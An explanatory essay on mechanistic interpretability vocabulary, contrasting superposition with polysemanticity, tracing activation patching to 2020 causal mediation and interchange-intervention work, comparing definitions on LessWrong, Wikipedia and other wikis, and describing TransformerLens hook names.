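Another model from Elhage and colleagues shows that Nanda's pairing is not exact. It has a ReLU in its hidden layer, so it has neurons and can have neuron superposition, but its task is only to reproduce its input. Elhage and colleagues point out that the hidden ReLU isn't useful for this task. Nanda's terms describe where superposition occurs, while "storage" and "computation" describe what the network uses it for.

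Later theorists mostly prefer the distinction by use. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, separates storing features from computing new ones. It reports a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of tasks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, a network of fixed depth that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. Nanda guessed that neuron superposition was harder because features sharing a neuron affect each other in messy ways, but wrote that he had "no idea" whether this was a problem for models in practice. The theorem supports his guess for those tasks, but it does not show what trained language models do.

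### Chan's three alternatives

Chan thinks most written sources distinguish the two terms, and he quotes Nanda's "Subtlety" bullet as an example. The confusion he describes was among researchers and grantmakers, and it came up in the two conversations that prompted his post. He gives three ways for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition.

1. **Features at right angles that do not line up with neurons.** This is the diagonal example. Training may settle on a good but imperfect solution, or one neuron may represent a mixture of two correlated features. The computation itself may also require mixing. A network can multiply two numbers using xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with neurons that respond to x + y and x − y. Those neurons look polysemantic to someone who regards x and y as the features.
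2. **Features that are not directions.** The researchers behind *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* scaled the activations in one layer of InceptionV1, which leaves their direction unchanged. In one case the label changed from "cougar" to "fire screen", so the direction alone did not determine what the network saw.
3. **No meaningful features.** A network could in theory memorise its answers in the binary digits of its weights, like a lookup table. Chan considers the known constructions too contrived to arise in training.

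A commenter suggested that a neuron or direction might also track a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see a direction that tracks entropy rise when a system warms up and again when two gases mix, and conclude that it was polysemantic. Chan replied that he had grouped this with computations that mix features, but agreed that the commenter's version was closer to the central issue. He added that he had mainly wanted to convey that superposition is a new and non-trivial idea, and accepted that much of the post had done the opposite.

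Chan rated imperfect training as one of the most likely alternatives to superposition, and it also has the most support. In his own small experiments, networks wide enough to reach zero loss still learned polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues, whose 2024 paper he cites, call this "incidental polysemanticity". When training starts from random weights, two features may happen to align most closely with the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports that Lecomte and colleagues proved this can happen even with more neurons than features. For example, if 100 features each land on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs will share a neuron on average.

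None of this shows how much polysemanticity in real language models has a cause other than superposition. Chan says he has no concrete demonstration and thinks superposition probably explains a substantial share. He cares about the distinction because the remedies differ. If a layer 10,000 neurons wide represents only ten features at right angles, a suitable rotation gives each feature its own axis, but no rotation can do that for a million features. He complains that people propose solving superposition with older methods for separating a few underlying factors, which address only the easier problem.

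Some published definitions also blur the terms. The 2024 survey defines superposition as features spreading over several neurons while neurons mix several features, which describes the diagonal example equally well. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses "polysemanticity" to mean that features far outnumber neurons, which is the usual definition of superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* keeps them apart, treating polysemanticity as the obstacle and superposition as a proposed explanation. The word "superposition" may contribute to the confusion. Chan's post notes in a footnote that a superposition in quantum mechanics is a combination of basis states and doesn't require more states than dimensions.

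### Which features can a network read back?

Under the 2022 definitions, a network in superposition "represents" more features than it has dimensions, but the definitions don't specify how accurately those features must be recoverable. Shi and colleagues define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a specified type can recover each feature to within a specified error. They use directions rather than neurons to avoid the confusion Nanda warned about, which arises when features are at right angles to each other but rotated relative to the neurons.

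The choice of decoder can change the answer. Suppose two independent features with equal variance share one dimension as an antipodal pair, so that h = f_1 − f_2. Each feature contributes half the variance of h, so a linear decoder can explain at most half the variance of either one. A decoder with a ReLU can read f_1 from positive values of h and f_2 from negative ones, and the share of variance it misses approaches zero as the features become sparser. The pair therefore passes a strict test with the ReLU decoder but not with the linear one.

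The number of dimensions a network needs also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that a linear decoder needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number of features on at once. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a width roughly proportional to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor. A network can't necessarily use exponentially many features, even though a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, as introductions to superposition often point out. Elhage and colleagues calculated that, if each feature is on a fixed fraction of the time, the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

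Chan also questions the 2022 model's penalty on even tiny positive interference, because he expects real networks to ignore interference that is small enough. As evidence, he cites a Google DeepMind paper in which sparse autoencoders that round small values to zero worked better than ordinary ones, though he notes that this interpretation is his own, not the paper's.

Sparse autoencoders are also the main tool for finding superposed features in real models, so how well anyone can test the theory depends partly on how reliable they are. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the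 directions a network uses.

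## Which terms renamed older ideas, and which changed meaning later?

In 2020, two groups used essentially the same technique as activation patching under other names. Nanda's explainer calls it "a technique introduced in the ROME paper", which had appeared earlier in 2022. Similar ideas also existed before the term "superposition", but the researchers who popularised it acknowledged them. "Mechanistic interpretability", by contrast, widened in meaning.

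### Activation patching on two prompts

Activation patching compares two runs of a model. In Nanda's example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, pause at one activation, and replace that activation with the saved one.
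3. Let the run finish, and measure how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat with other activations to find out which ones matter.

A convenient measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose this is 4 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 2.6 after the patch. The patch has then recovered (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3), or 80%, of the difference.

If an MLP retrieves the city at the landmark's last token and a later head copies it to "in", the effect of a patch should depend on the layer. Patching the residual stream at the landmark's last token should change the answer if done just after that MLP, but not after the head has copied the city. Patching at "in" should change the answer only after the head has copied the city there.

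Both prompts are about the location of a famous building, so patching an activation that carries only "this is a landmark" makes no difference. Nanda advises using prompts with the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up. His own pair fits this advice only if the tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into two tokens. If every word is one token, "in" is fifth in one prompt and fourth in the other, and the researcher has to match positions by their role.

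### Causal tracing and path patching

The ROME paper, by Meng and colleagues, is about locating and editing facts in language models. Its main version of the technique is causal tracing, which uses the same prompt for the clean and corrupted runs. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", then restores one clean activation at a time.

Using noise removes the need to find a matching prompt, but it destroys more information. The model may no longer detect that the subject is a landmark or even a place, so restoring an activation that carries only this general information could improve the answer. Noise may also produce activations unlike any the model normally has. Nanda is unsure which method is better, and apologises that people often use the two names interchangeably.

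Path patching, from Redwood's study of the John and Mary sentences, tests a connection between two components. If a researcher patches the output of the MLP that retrieves "Paris", every later component receives the change, and the result does not show which of them used it. Path patching passes the change only to a chosen component, such as the head that copies the city. In the simplest version, the researcher edits what that head reads:

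new input = corrupted residual stream − corrupted MLP output + clean MLP output

Redwood's version also counts indirect routes through other MLPs, but not through other attention heads.

| Method | How the runs differ | What the researcher replaces | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Two prompts | One activation, for all later components | The activation carries information that distinguishes the prompts |
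| Causal tracing | Noise on the subject's embeddings | One activation, for all later components | The activation carries information that the noise destroyed |
| Path patching | Usually two prompts | One component's output, as it affects a second component | The first component affects the answer through the second |

### The same operation in 2020

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied gender bias in language models using mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the direct effect of a cause from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. The survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023) describes how they changed a profession such as "nurse" to "man" and treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables.

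Let Y(x, z) be a measure of the model's output, such as its preference for "he" over "she", when the input is x and one component has the value z. Let Z(x) be the value the component would normally have on input x. In their usual form, as differences, the two effects are

direct effect = Y(man, Z(nurse)) − Y(nurse, Z(nurse))

indirect effect = Y(nurse, Z(man)) − Y(nurse, Z(nurse))

The first term of the indirect effect describes a run on one input with one activation taken from a run on another. Nanda's experiment is the same, with the Colosseum prompt in place of "nurse" and the Eiffel Tower prompt in place of "man". The findings are also similar. Vig and colleagues found that the bias effects were concentrated in a small part of the network, and Nanda reports that patching often finds computation to be "extremely localised".

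In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), Geiger and colleagues used the operation on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They came to call it an "interchange intervention". *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as the model's output on a base input when chosen variables are set to the values they would have on a source input.

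Vig and colleagues wanted to know how much of an effect passes through a component. Geiger's group developed the operation into a test of what a component represents. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and storing their sum in a particular place. The stored sum should then be 3 for the base input 1, 2, 3 and 9 for the source input 4, 5, 6. If the stored value from the source run is copied into the base run, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. That answer supports the hypothesis, and any other counts against it.

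Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, scored intervention tests by comparing the network with a simpler causal model. A pair of inputs counted as a success if the same intervention gave the same result in the network and the causal model. They reported success rates only for pairs where the intervention changed the answer, because otherwise a component that did nothing could appear to pass.

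Both 2020 papers date from April. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) credits them with the first applications of activation patching to neural networks and corrects Nanda's attribution in a footnote. The ROME paper can still be credited with the version that uses noisy embeddings, but probably not with the name "activation patching", because by Nanda's own account the paper called both versions "causal tracing".

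Someone who makes this mistake can still run the experiment, but if they know only the name "activation patching", they could easily miss two developments of the method. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used interchange interventions to train networks to follow a chosen causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a later extension that transforms the activations into new coordinates, swaps values there and transforms them back. This is useful when a feature is a direction spread over many neurons, as it usually is under superposition.

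Nanda lists synonyms in many entries, such as "Ablation aka Knockout", but gives none for activation patching, even though it had older names.

### Older relatives of superposition

Elhage and colleagues write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that "Feature superposition isn't a novel idea", and they say their main contribution was to demonstrate it directly in a network and explain when it occurs. The earliest use of "superposition" for neural networks that they know of is by Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the embedding of a word with several meanings is a superposition of the vectors for each meaning. For example, the embedding of "seal" might be a weighted sum of one vector for the animal and another for the stamp.

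That usage refers to adding vectors and doesn't require more meanings than dimensions. Cheung and colleagues used the term for storing several complete models in one set of parameters. So the 2022 paper narrowed the meaning of an existing word more than it renamed an older idea.

The narrower meaning is useful because the older phrase "distributed representation" is ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues explain this with 16 objects, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A local code has one neuron for each combination, such as "red triangle", and needs 16. There are two ways to make it more distributed:

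- Use four neurons for the shapes and four for the colours. This needs eight neurons and represents each property separately.
- Give each object its own pattern of four on-or-off neurons. This also works, because 2⁴ = 16.

Elhage and colleagues call the separation of properties "decomposability", and associate superposition with representing more items than there are neurons. The more compact code can misrepresent colours when two objects are present at once. If two of its neurons encode colour, with red as 01, blue as 10 and green as 11, turning on the patterns for red and blue together gives the pattern for green. The eight-neuron code would show both colours correctly, but not which colour belonged to which shape.

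Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. If at most k of n numbers are non-zero, the number of measurements m has to be at least a constant times

k log(n/k)

With n = 10,000 features, of which at most k = 100 are on, k log(n/k) is about 460 using natural logarithms. Elhage and colleagues used this kind of result to put an upper bound on how much superposition their toy model could have. The toy model has to recover its features with one matrix, a bias and a ReLU. Compressed sensing algorithms can do more than that, so a limit on them also applies to the model.

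In compressed sensing, the researcher knows how the measurements combine the original numbers. Sparse coding covers the harder case where the researcher must also learn how they are combined, as when looking for features in a trained network. Neuroscientists usually apply sparse coding the other way round, treating the neurons as a sparse code for the input.

This older work soon proved useful on artificial data. In a comment published with the paper, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge report that a sparse autoencoder recovered features almost identical to the ones they had built into the data. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

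Elhage and colleagues also added connections to other work that readers pointed out after publication, and said they did not understand that work well enough to review it in detail. Nanda's section on superposition includes little of this history and does not mention compressed sensing or distributed representations.

### Why Olah wrote "mechanistic"

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the series of articles that began in 2020 with *Zoom In*. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. Researchers were becoming sceptical of those methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the circuits approach was new and important in computer vision.

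Natural language processing (NLP) researchers had been publishing analyses of networks' internals since at least 2016. They had a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a track at their field's main conference from 2020. They were already studying neurons and attention heads, training probes and running causal interventions when Olah and some of his colleagues turned to language models in 2021. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the methods and goals of Olah and his colleagues continued this earlier NLP work.

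NLP researchers and newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rarely met. Many of the newcomers came to the field from outside NLP, often because they worried that AI posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their research on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. NLP researchers often didn't know this work existed, and their absence from the forums may have looked like a lack of interest. When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, some NLP researchers complained that they were rediscovering known results.

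Saphra and Wiegreffe both worked in the older community and cite their own earlier papers as part of its work, so their account comes from one side. But they discussed the paper with Nanda and Olah, and they credit the newer community with making the field popular.

They find four senses of "mechanistic interpretability" in use:

1. **Narrow technical:** finding the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output.
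2. **Broad technical:** any description of a network's internals.
3. **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
4. **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research on AI, especially on language models.

The senses give different answers for quite ordinary research:

| Research | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
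| NLP researchers patch activations to find a mechanism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone in the newer community trains a probe but runs no intervention | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NLP researchers test only a model's answers | No | No | No | Yes |

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the last sense partly by incentives. NLP researchers began to use the more fashionable label for work they were already doing because students needed advisers and funders people to fund.

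### The explainer's definition and two later ones

The first entry in Nanda's explainer gives a technical definition of mechanistic interpretability, the one about reverse engineering a network's weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe are therefore only partly fair when they say that he avoided a strict technical definition and wrote instead that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. That phrase comes from a section comparing it with the rest of the field, where Nanda warns that he is biased.

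His examples already stretched this definition in 2022. He calls reverse engineering the weights the "gold-standard of evidence", but notes that Redwood's researchers relied mainly on activation patching and path patching to find the John and Mary circuit. Researchers can use these interventions to find which parts matter and how they connect without decoding the weights. He also lists activation patching as a mechanistic technique, but places the ROME paper, his source for the technique, outside mechanistic interpretability.

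Some forum writers have since widened "mech interp" to cover any technique that examines weights or activations to understand, explain or predict a model's behaviour. People once called these "transparency techniques". The same writers call the older project "ambitious mech interp". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses the wider sense, so a probe that predicts a model's behaviour well can count as mech interp even if nobody knows what algorithm the model runs.

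Older texts are now easy to misread. A writer in 2022 who said that mechanistic interpretability would let researchers detect a deceptive model probably meant that they would do so by reverse-engineering the model's computation. A reader today may think the writer meant a probe for deception. A probe is much easier to build, but a successful one would not show that the older prediction was right.

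Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter definition. For them, a mechanistic explanation has to meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** it explains the network itself, not a larger system with tools or prompting strategies. This excludes explanations that rely on reading a chatbot's written reasoning.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, not just to a convenient idealisation.
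- **Causal-mechanistic:** it gives the steps from cause to effect without gaps. A correlation is not enough, and neither is a statement of what a component is for.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show it to be wrong.

They want explanations to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Two programs can sort every list correctly using different algorithms, so an accurate explanation of one could be wrong about the other.

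A probe with no intervention doesn't meet this definition because it shows only a correlation. Activation patching provides causal evidence, but finding one important activation leaves other steps in the causal chain unexplained. A strict reading could exclude some of the field's best-known results. Nanda lists induction heads as an "end-to-end circuit", but Saphra and Wiegreffe say they would not meet an end-to-end requirement. To meet it, researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeated pattern and how it turns the attended token into a prediction.

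Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that active researchers already need causal explanations of real components. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that current work rarely refers to causality, which suggests that the proposed definition describes what the field ought to do more than what it does. The definition also partly reflects the field's culture, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that whole systems could be studied causally too and that the field's focus on models is a historical accident.

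### Do the new names help?

Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides to the field often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Readers who start there may not hear about mistakes that other researchers have already learned from. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, so a high score could be weak evidence of what a model had learned. They responded by developing better baselines. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check by comparing trained sparse autoencoders with nearly random ones. Researchers familiar with the probing work would have had good reason to try this sooner.

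"Activation patching" is a good name because it describes the procedure to a newcomer, which "causal mediation analysis" does not, and it doesn't commit the researcher to a particular purpose. "Superposition" made a useful distinction within an ambiguous older phrase, and "mechanistic" marked a real change of method in computer vision. The newer community also made its own discoveries. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the work on induction heads with explaining how pairs of attention heads interact, where earlier studies had described heads one at a time.

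The problems come mostly from leaving out old names, rather than from adding new ones. For activation patching, a few words in the explainer about the older terminology would have been enough. "Mechanistic interpretability" is harder to fix because which research counts as part of the field depends on the sense used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is the clearest of those compared here, but so much published work already uses the wider sense that readers will probably have to keep checking which sense a writer means.

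## What do community wikis say these terms mean?

LessWrong's one-sentence description of superposition stayed the same from December 2023 until at least October 2025, although anyone with an account can correct a bad definition there and the list of posts below the description included a correction. Nanda's explainer differs from the wiki in that he alone is responsible for its definitions.

### How posts get onto a tag page

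Applying a tag to a LessWrong post counts as a vote that the tag is relevant. Other users can vote the relevance up or down, and votes from users with more karma, the site's reputation points, count for more. The post keeps the tag as long as the total is positive. Tag pages sort posts by relevance by default, so popular posts do not necessarily come first.

On the page for LessWrong's *Transformers* tag, the first post had a relevance score of 5 and 37 points from readers, while a post with a relevance score of 2 and 232 points came third. With relevance scores this low, one or two voters can reorder a page.

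Many of those voters tag their own posts. A copy of the Superposition tag's history on LessWrong lists 16 times that someone added the tag to a post, and in at least 12 of them that person had written the post. According to the site's FAQ, a tag can "drift" because many people apply it without reading the description. One possible example is a post about formalising "quantum concepts", which its author tagged Superposition. In October 2025 it ranked ninth under the tag with 8 points, two places above the 289-point post for *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders.

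A tag's history can also record changes to its description. For example, the history of LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* tag lists version 1.2.0 of the text, with its editor and a date in November 2020. Readers can use these entries to find out who worded a definition, but they have to find them among the records of tagged posts.

Alignment Forum shows the same description as LessWrong, but lists 17 posts below it instead of 33. Alignment Forum also keeps its own scores, so the top post had 69 points there and 154 on LessWrong. The shorter list is more useful to someone looking for a definition. The post linking to *Toy Models of Superposition* was twelfth on Alignment Forum, but it was not among the 15 posts that LessWrong initially displayed.

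### What is missing from the superposition sentence

Elhage and colleagues write in their abstract that models store "additional sparse features in 'superposition'". The word "additional" is important because it means that the features outnumber the dimensions. The tag's description, "neural nets representing concepts as a superposition of many neurons", omits this point.

The sentence therefore also fits a larger version of the earlier layer with two features along the diagonals of two neurons. Each feature is spread over the neurons, but the features do not outnumber the neurons, so they are not in superposition.

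The sentence also excludes some real cases. In the earlier example, 100 neurons each represent one Python feature and one romance-novel feature, so no concept is spread over many neurons.

If we read "superposition" more charitably, in its older sense of a weighted sum, the sentence is true but leaves out what was new in 2022.

Readers who go on to the posts can find a correction. In October 2025 the fifth post listed was Chan's *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which defines the term by features and dimensions. Chan thinks that confusing terminology has wasted hours of his time as a grantmaker, and that his own muddled thinking about concepts has wasted dozens or even hundreds of hours of his time as a researcher, but he does not blame the wiki for either. Alignment Forum users also filed his post under *Definitions*, a tag for posts that try to clarify what a word means,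 within six days of its publication. But readers can also see a tag's description by hovering over its name, and those who stop there may never see the correction.

### The other tags

LessWrong's coverage of the field's vocabulary is patchy:

| Subject | Description | Last edited | Paper cited in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Three short paragraphs | 22 January 2025 | None |
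| Sparse autoencoders | Two sentences and a pointer to further reading | 6 April 2024 | Not named in the two sentences |
| Superposition | One sentence | 5 December 2023 | None |
| Transformer circuits | "This page is a stub" | No definition yet | None |
| Polysemanticity, induction heads, residual stream | Apparently no tag | – | – |

The longest description, for LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)*, is under 900 characters. It defines mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to understand how networks perform their tasks, "for example by finding circuits in transformer models", and contrasts this with methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's answer. This fairly summarizes the distinction Olah wanted to make. The date of the last edit comes from *Interpretability (ML & AI)* on GreaterWrong, a separate site that displays LessWrong's pages in a plainer layout.

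The description's earlier statement that a model "can't tell you why it made that output" is now easy to misread. A chatbot will readily give a reason if asked, but that reason may not match the computation that produced the answer.

The description for GreaterWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* tag defines the technique by what researchers hope it will do, which is to decompose activations into "a sum of interpretable components". Joseph Bloom, who worked on sparse autoencoders himself, last edited the description in April 2024, and it doesn't reflect later posts that question this hope, although the list of well over 100 posts below it includes them. In March 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted negative results and said it was giving sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

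Posts about the missing terms appear under broader tags. LessWrong's *Transformer Circuits* tag includes *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which studies polysemantic neurons. The Transformers tag includes a post about how the size of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and a copy of that tag on GreaterWrong lists one about how induction heads work. Both tags are stubs, so newcomers won't find a definition there.

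Citations are lacking partly because the system began without support for them. The FAQ dates from July 2020, according to GreaterWrong's *Wiki/Tagging*. In the discussion below it, a user asked how to add references, and a team member replied that the software did not support them yet and suggested putting links in the description. The guidelines recommend, but do not require, pointing readers to the post that introduced a concept.

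A wiki's citation does not always lead to a paper. The description in GreaterWrong's *AI interpretability*, a copy of an entry from the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, opens with the same sentence as LessWrong's interpretability tag. Its footnote leads to the Alignment Forum version of that tag, which has the same wording and cites no paper for it.

The tags work much better as reading lists than as definitions. The FAQ's rule of thumb is that a new tag should have at least three high-quality posts, preferably by two or more authors, so a well-understood term with too few posts does not qualify. Users also have more reason to maintain the lists than the descriptions, since tagging their own posts can bring them readers.

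### AISafety.info

AISafety.info is a question-and-answer site about AI safety for readers with a wide range of backgrounds. Its contributors try to keep each answer short and free of jargon. One of them said in a forum discussion that they didn't really know whether polysemanticity and superposition were very different, or whether monosemantic and polysemantic neurons were the same thing as disentangled and distributed representations. They asked for papers that explained the difference, offered to write a new answer, and invited the reader who had raised the problem to edit the site's documents directly.

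This admission is better evidence of confusion than an imprecise sentence, because someone helping to explain the terms said they could not tell them apart, though it comes from only one person. The admission also shows that the site had a way to correct mistakes and that at least one contributor was looking for corrections.

The site's article *What are polysemantic neurons?* attributes polysemantic neurons to superposition, but describes superposition as combining several features in individual neurons. That is almost the definition of a polysemantic neuron, so the explanation is mostly circular.

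Two copies of *What are polysemantic neurons?* also explain sparse autoencoders differently. In the Effective Altruism Forum copy, the autoencoders decompose a network's polysemantic neurons into a larger number of monosemantic neurons, which could suggest that researchers split the neurons of the original network. The LessWrong copy makes it clearer that the autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the first one's activations. The LessWrong copy includes a request for feedback and directs readers to AISafety.info for the current version, but a search engine can still lead someone to either copy.

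Both copies quote Olah's remark that superposition had become "primarily an engineering problem", but add that some researchers, such as Ryan Greenblatt, were more sceptical about sparse autoencoders. Including the disagreement was a good decision, given the later negative results.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia has the strictest rules of these sites. Editors must base articles on published, reliable sources and may not add their own research. They can use blogs and other self-published material only in limited cases, such as work by established experts. These rules are awkward for mechanistic interpretability because Anthropic published several of the field's main papers on its own website.

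The article on mechanistic interpretability has many references, but some support the text better than others. Its account of how Olah coined the name relies on Saphra and Wiegreffe, who investigated the question. One reference for its description of how the field might help identify risks from AI is a magazine story about a start-up that had raised $50 million. A news story like this meets the rules' preference for independent publishers, but it is less informative than a technical paper would be.

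The article does not define superposition. Wikipedia's separate article on polysemanticity distinguishes the two terms well. Its editors define polysemanticity as neurons responding to several unrelated concepts, then present superposition as the dominant explanation and give the argument about features and dimensions. They also describe a 2026 challenge to that explanation, but their references for it are pages on the website of Goodfire, an interpretability company. They do not mention incidental polysemanticity, the better-supported alternative that Chan discussed.

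A third article, on circuits, is less careful. Its editors define polysemantic neurons as responding to unrelated concepts "due to" superposition, which makes the hypothesis part of the definition. Their link for "superposition" leads to an unwritten article. They also describe an induction head as two attention heads working in sequence and "primarily responsible" for in-context learning, with no reference beside the claim. If readers take in-context learning to mean few-shot learning, the ablations in larger models do not support this claim.

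The circuits article also changes the three claims of *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues' third claim was universality, the idea that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The editors left it out and split the second claim in two, so the article still lists three. Readers can discover this only by opening *Zoom In*, which the article cites. Wikipedia's rules make mistakes easier to trace but don't ensure that anyone has checked the paraphrase.

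### Wikis that a machine may have written

Some recent wikis have long, fluent entries and no named author. Longterm Wiki's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* has a field called "llmSummary" in its page data, which suggests that a language model wrote at least the summary. The next two examples may also be machine-written, but that is a guess based on their style and format. They illustrate a type of mistake, though two entries cannot show how common it is.

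Orange Pill Wiki's *Superposition (Interpretability)* opens by defining superposition as a single neuron responding to multiple unrelated concepts, which is actually polysemanticity. Further down, the entry gives the correct account, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons to represent them with. It then credits superposition with explaining polysemanticity, but that explanation would be circular under the opening definition, because the two terms would mean the same thing.

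The entry also credits Anthropic with discovering superposition, although Elhage and colleagues wrote that the idea was not new. Its closing reading list includes *Zoom In*, *Toy Models of Superposition* and Nanda's explainer, which it dates to 2023 instead of 2022. Readers could use those sources to correct the definition, but a newcomer might see no reason to open them because the entry, unlike LessWrong's single sentence, is long and detailed.

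The mistake in Envisioning's *Incidental Polysemanticity* is harder to notice. The entry defines the term as a neuron encoding unrelated concepts "due to representational compression". In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues use the term for the alternative described earlier, which can occur without a shortage of neurons. The two explanations are compatible, but a reader who relied on the entry would learn the older explanation under the newer one's name.

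## How do software libraries and courses fix a term's meaning?

A programmer who requests `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` from TransformerLens gets one particular array of numbers, so the name works as a definition. A "hook" is a point in the model where a researcher can read or replace an activation. Nanda could call "feature" fuzzy in his explainer, but when he wrote the library he had to decide which array each name would return.

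### One attention head, name by name

In the explainer, Nanda lists seven names for the stages of an attention head. The table shows them for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with "The cat sat on the" as the input. In each shape, 1 is the number of prompts and 12 is the number of heads.

| Name | What the array holds | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| `q` | Queries | 1 × 6 × 12 × 64 |
| `k` | Keys | 1 × 6 × 12 × 64 |
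| `attn_scores` | Scores before softmax | 1 × 12 × 6 × 6 |
| `pattern` | Attention weights after softmax | 1 × 12 × 6 × 6 |
| `v` | Values | 1 × 6 × 12 × 64 |
| `z` | Average of the values, weighted by `pattern` | 1 × 6 × 12 × 64 |
| `result` | `z` multiplied by W_O, separately for each head | 1 × 6 × 12 × 768 |

The text has five tokens, but the arrays have six positions because TransformerLens normally adds a token at the start. It does this because heads tend to use the first position as a resting state, according to *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. People who forget the extra token read the wrong position.

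"The head's output" could mean the 64 numbers in `z` or the 768 in `result`, and only `result` is in a form that the head can add to the residual stream. The names `z` and `result` remove this ambiguity, but `z` is meaningless to anyone who hasn't seen the code.

The residual stream has three names in each layer:

resid_mid = resid_pre + attention output

resid_post = resid_mid + MLP output

The library counts layers from 0, so the starting vector x_0 is `resid_pre` in layer 0, and the total after GPT-2 Small's last layer is `resid_post` in layer 11. "The residual stream at layer 5" could mean any of the three arrays, and a writer can avoid this ambiguity by giving the array's name. Other libraries use different names. In Penzai, a library from Google DeepMind, the stream is found along an axis called "embedding", according to Penzai's *model_parts*, although Elhage and colleagues had argued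 against that word in 2021.

Some models do not have all three arrays. In GPT-J and Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP both read `resid_pre`, so the stream never contains the attention output without the MLP output. TransformerLens leaves out `resid_mid` for these models.

### The code is right where its description is wrong

For each head, `QK` returns W_Q W_K^T and `OV` returns W_V W_O. In GPT-2 Small, both are 768-by-768 matrices, which the library stores as pairs of thin matrices to save memory. The order of multiplication is correct for software that treats vectors as rows and multiplies them by matrices on the right.

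TransformerLens users take "QK circuit" to mean the matrix between two residual stream vectors, as in Nanda's explainer, whereas Elhage and colleagues usually meant the vocabulary-sized matrix.

The text beside the code in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components.abstract_attention* attributes both of the smaller matrices to the 2021 paper without mentioning this difference. It also gives the QK matrix as W_Q^T W_K, the same slip as in the explainer, before correctly listing the two factors that the code returns. The OV entry includes a note apologising for the change of convention, but the QK entry has no such note. The QK entry also uses "pattern" for the scores, although the array called `pattern` holds the weights after softmax.

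The best argument for treating the code as the definition is that running code exposes mistakes that can go unnoticed in a description. A programmer who ran the printed formula, for example, would soon notice that the result had the wrong shape.

### The same name in version 3

Jonah Larson, the library's primary maintainer since February 2026, announced a major redesign that April. Earlier versions had to reimplement every type of model inside TransformerLens. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the new version keeps the original model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and attaches hooks to it. At release, the new version supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

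The redesign also changed the preferred names from `hook_resid_pre` to `hook_in` and from `hook_resid_post` to `hook_out`. The old names still work, but Larson lists their removal as a candidate change for version 4. The new names are easier to guess because they follow one pattern throughout the model. They are also less informative, because they drop "resid", which identified the array as the residual stream.

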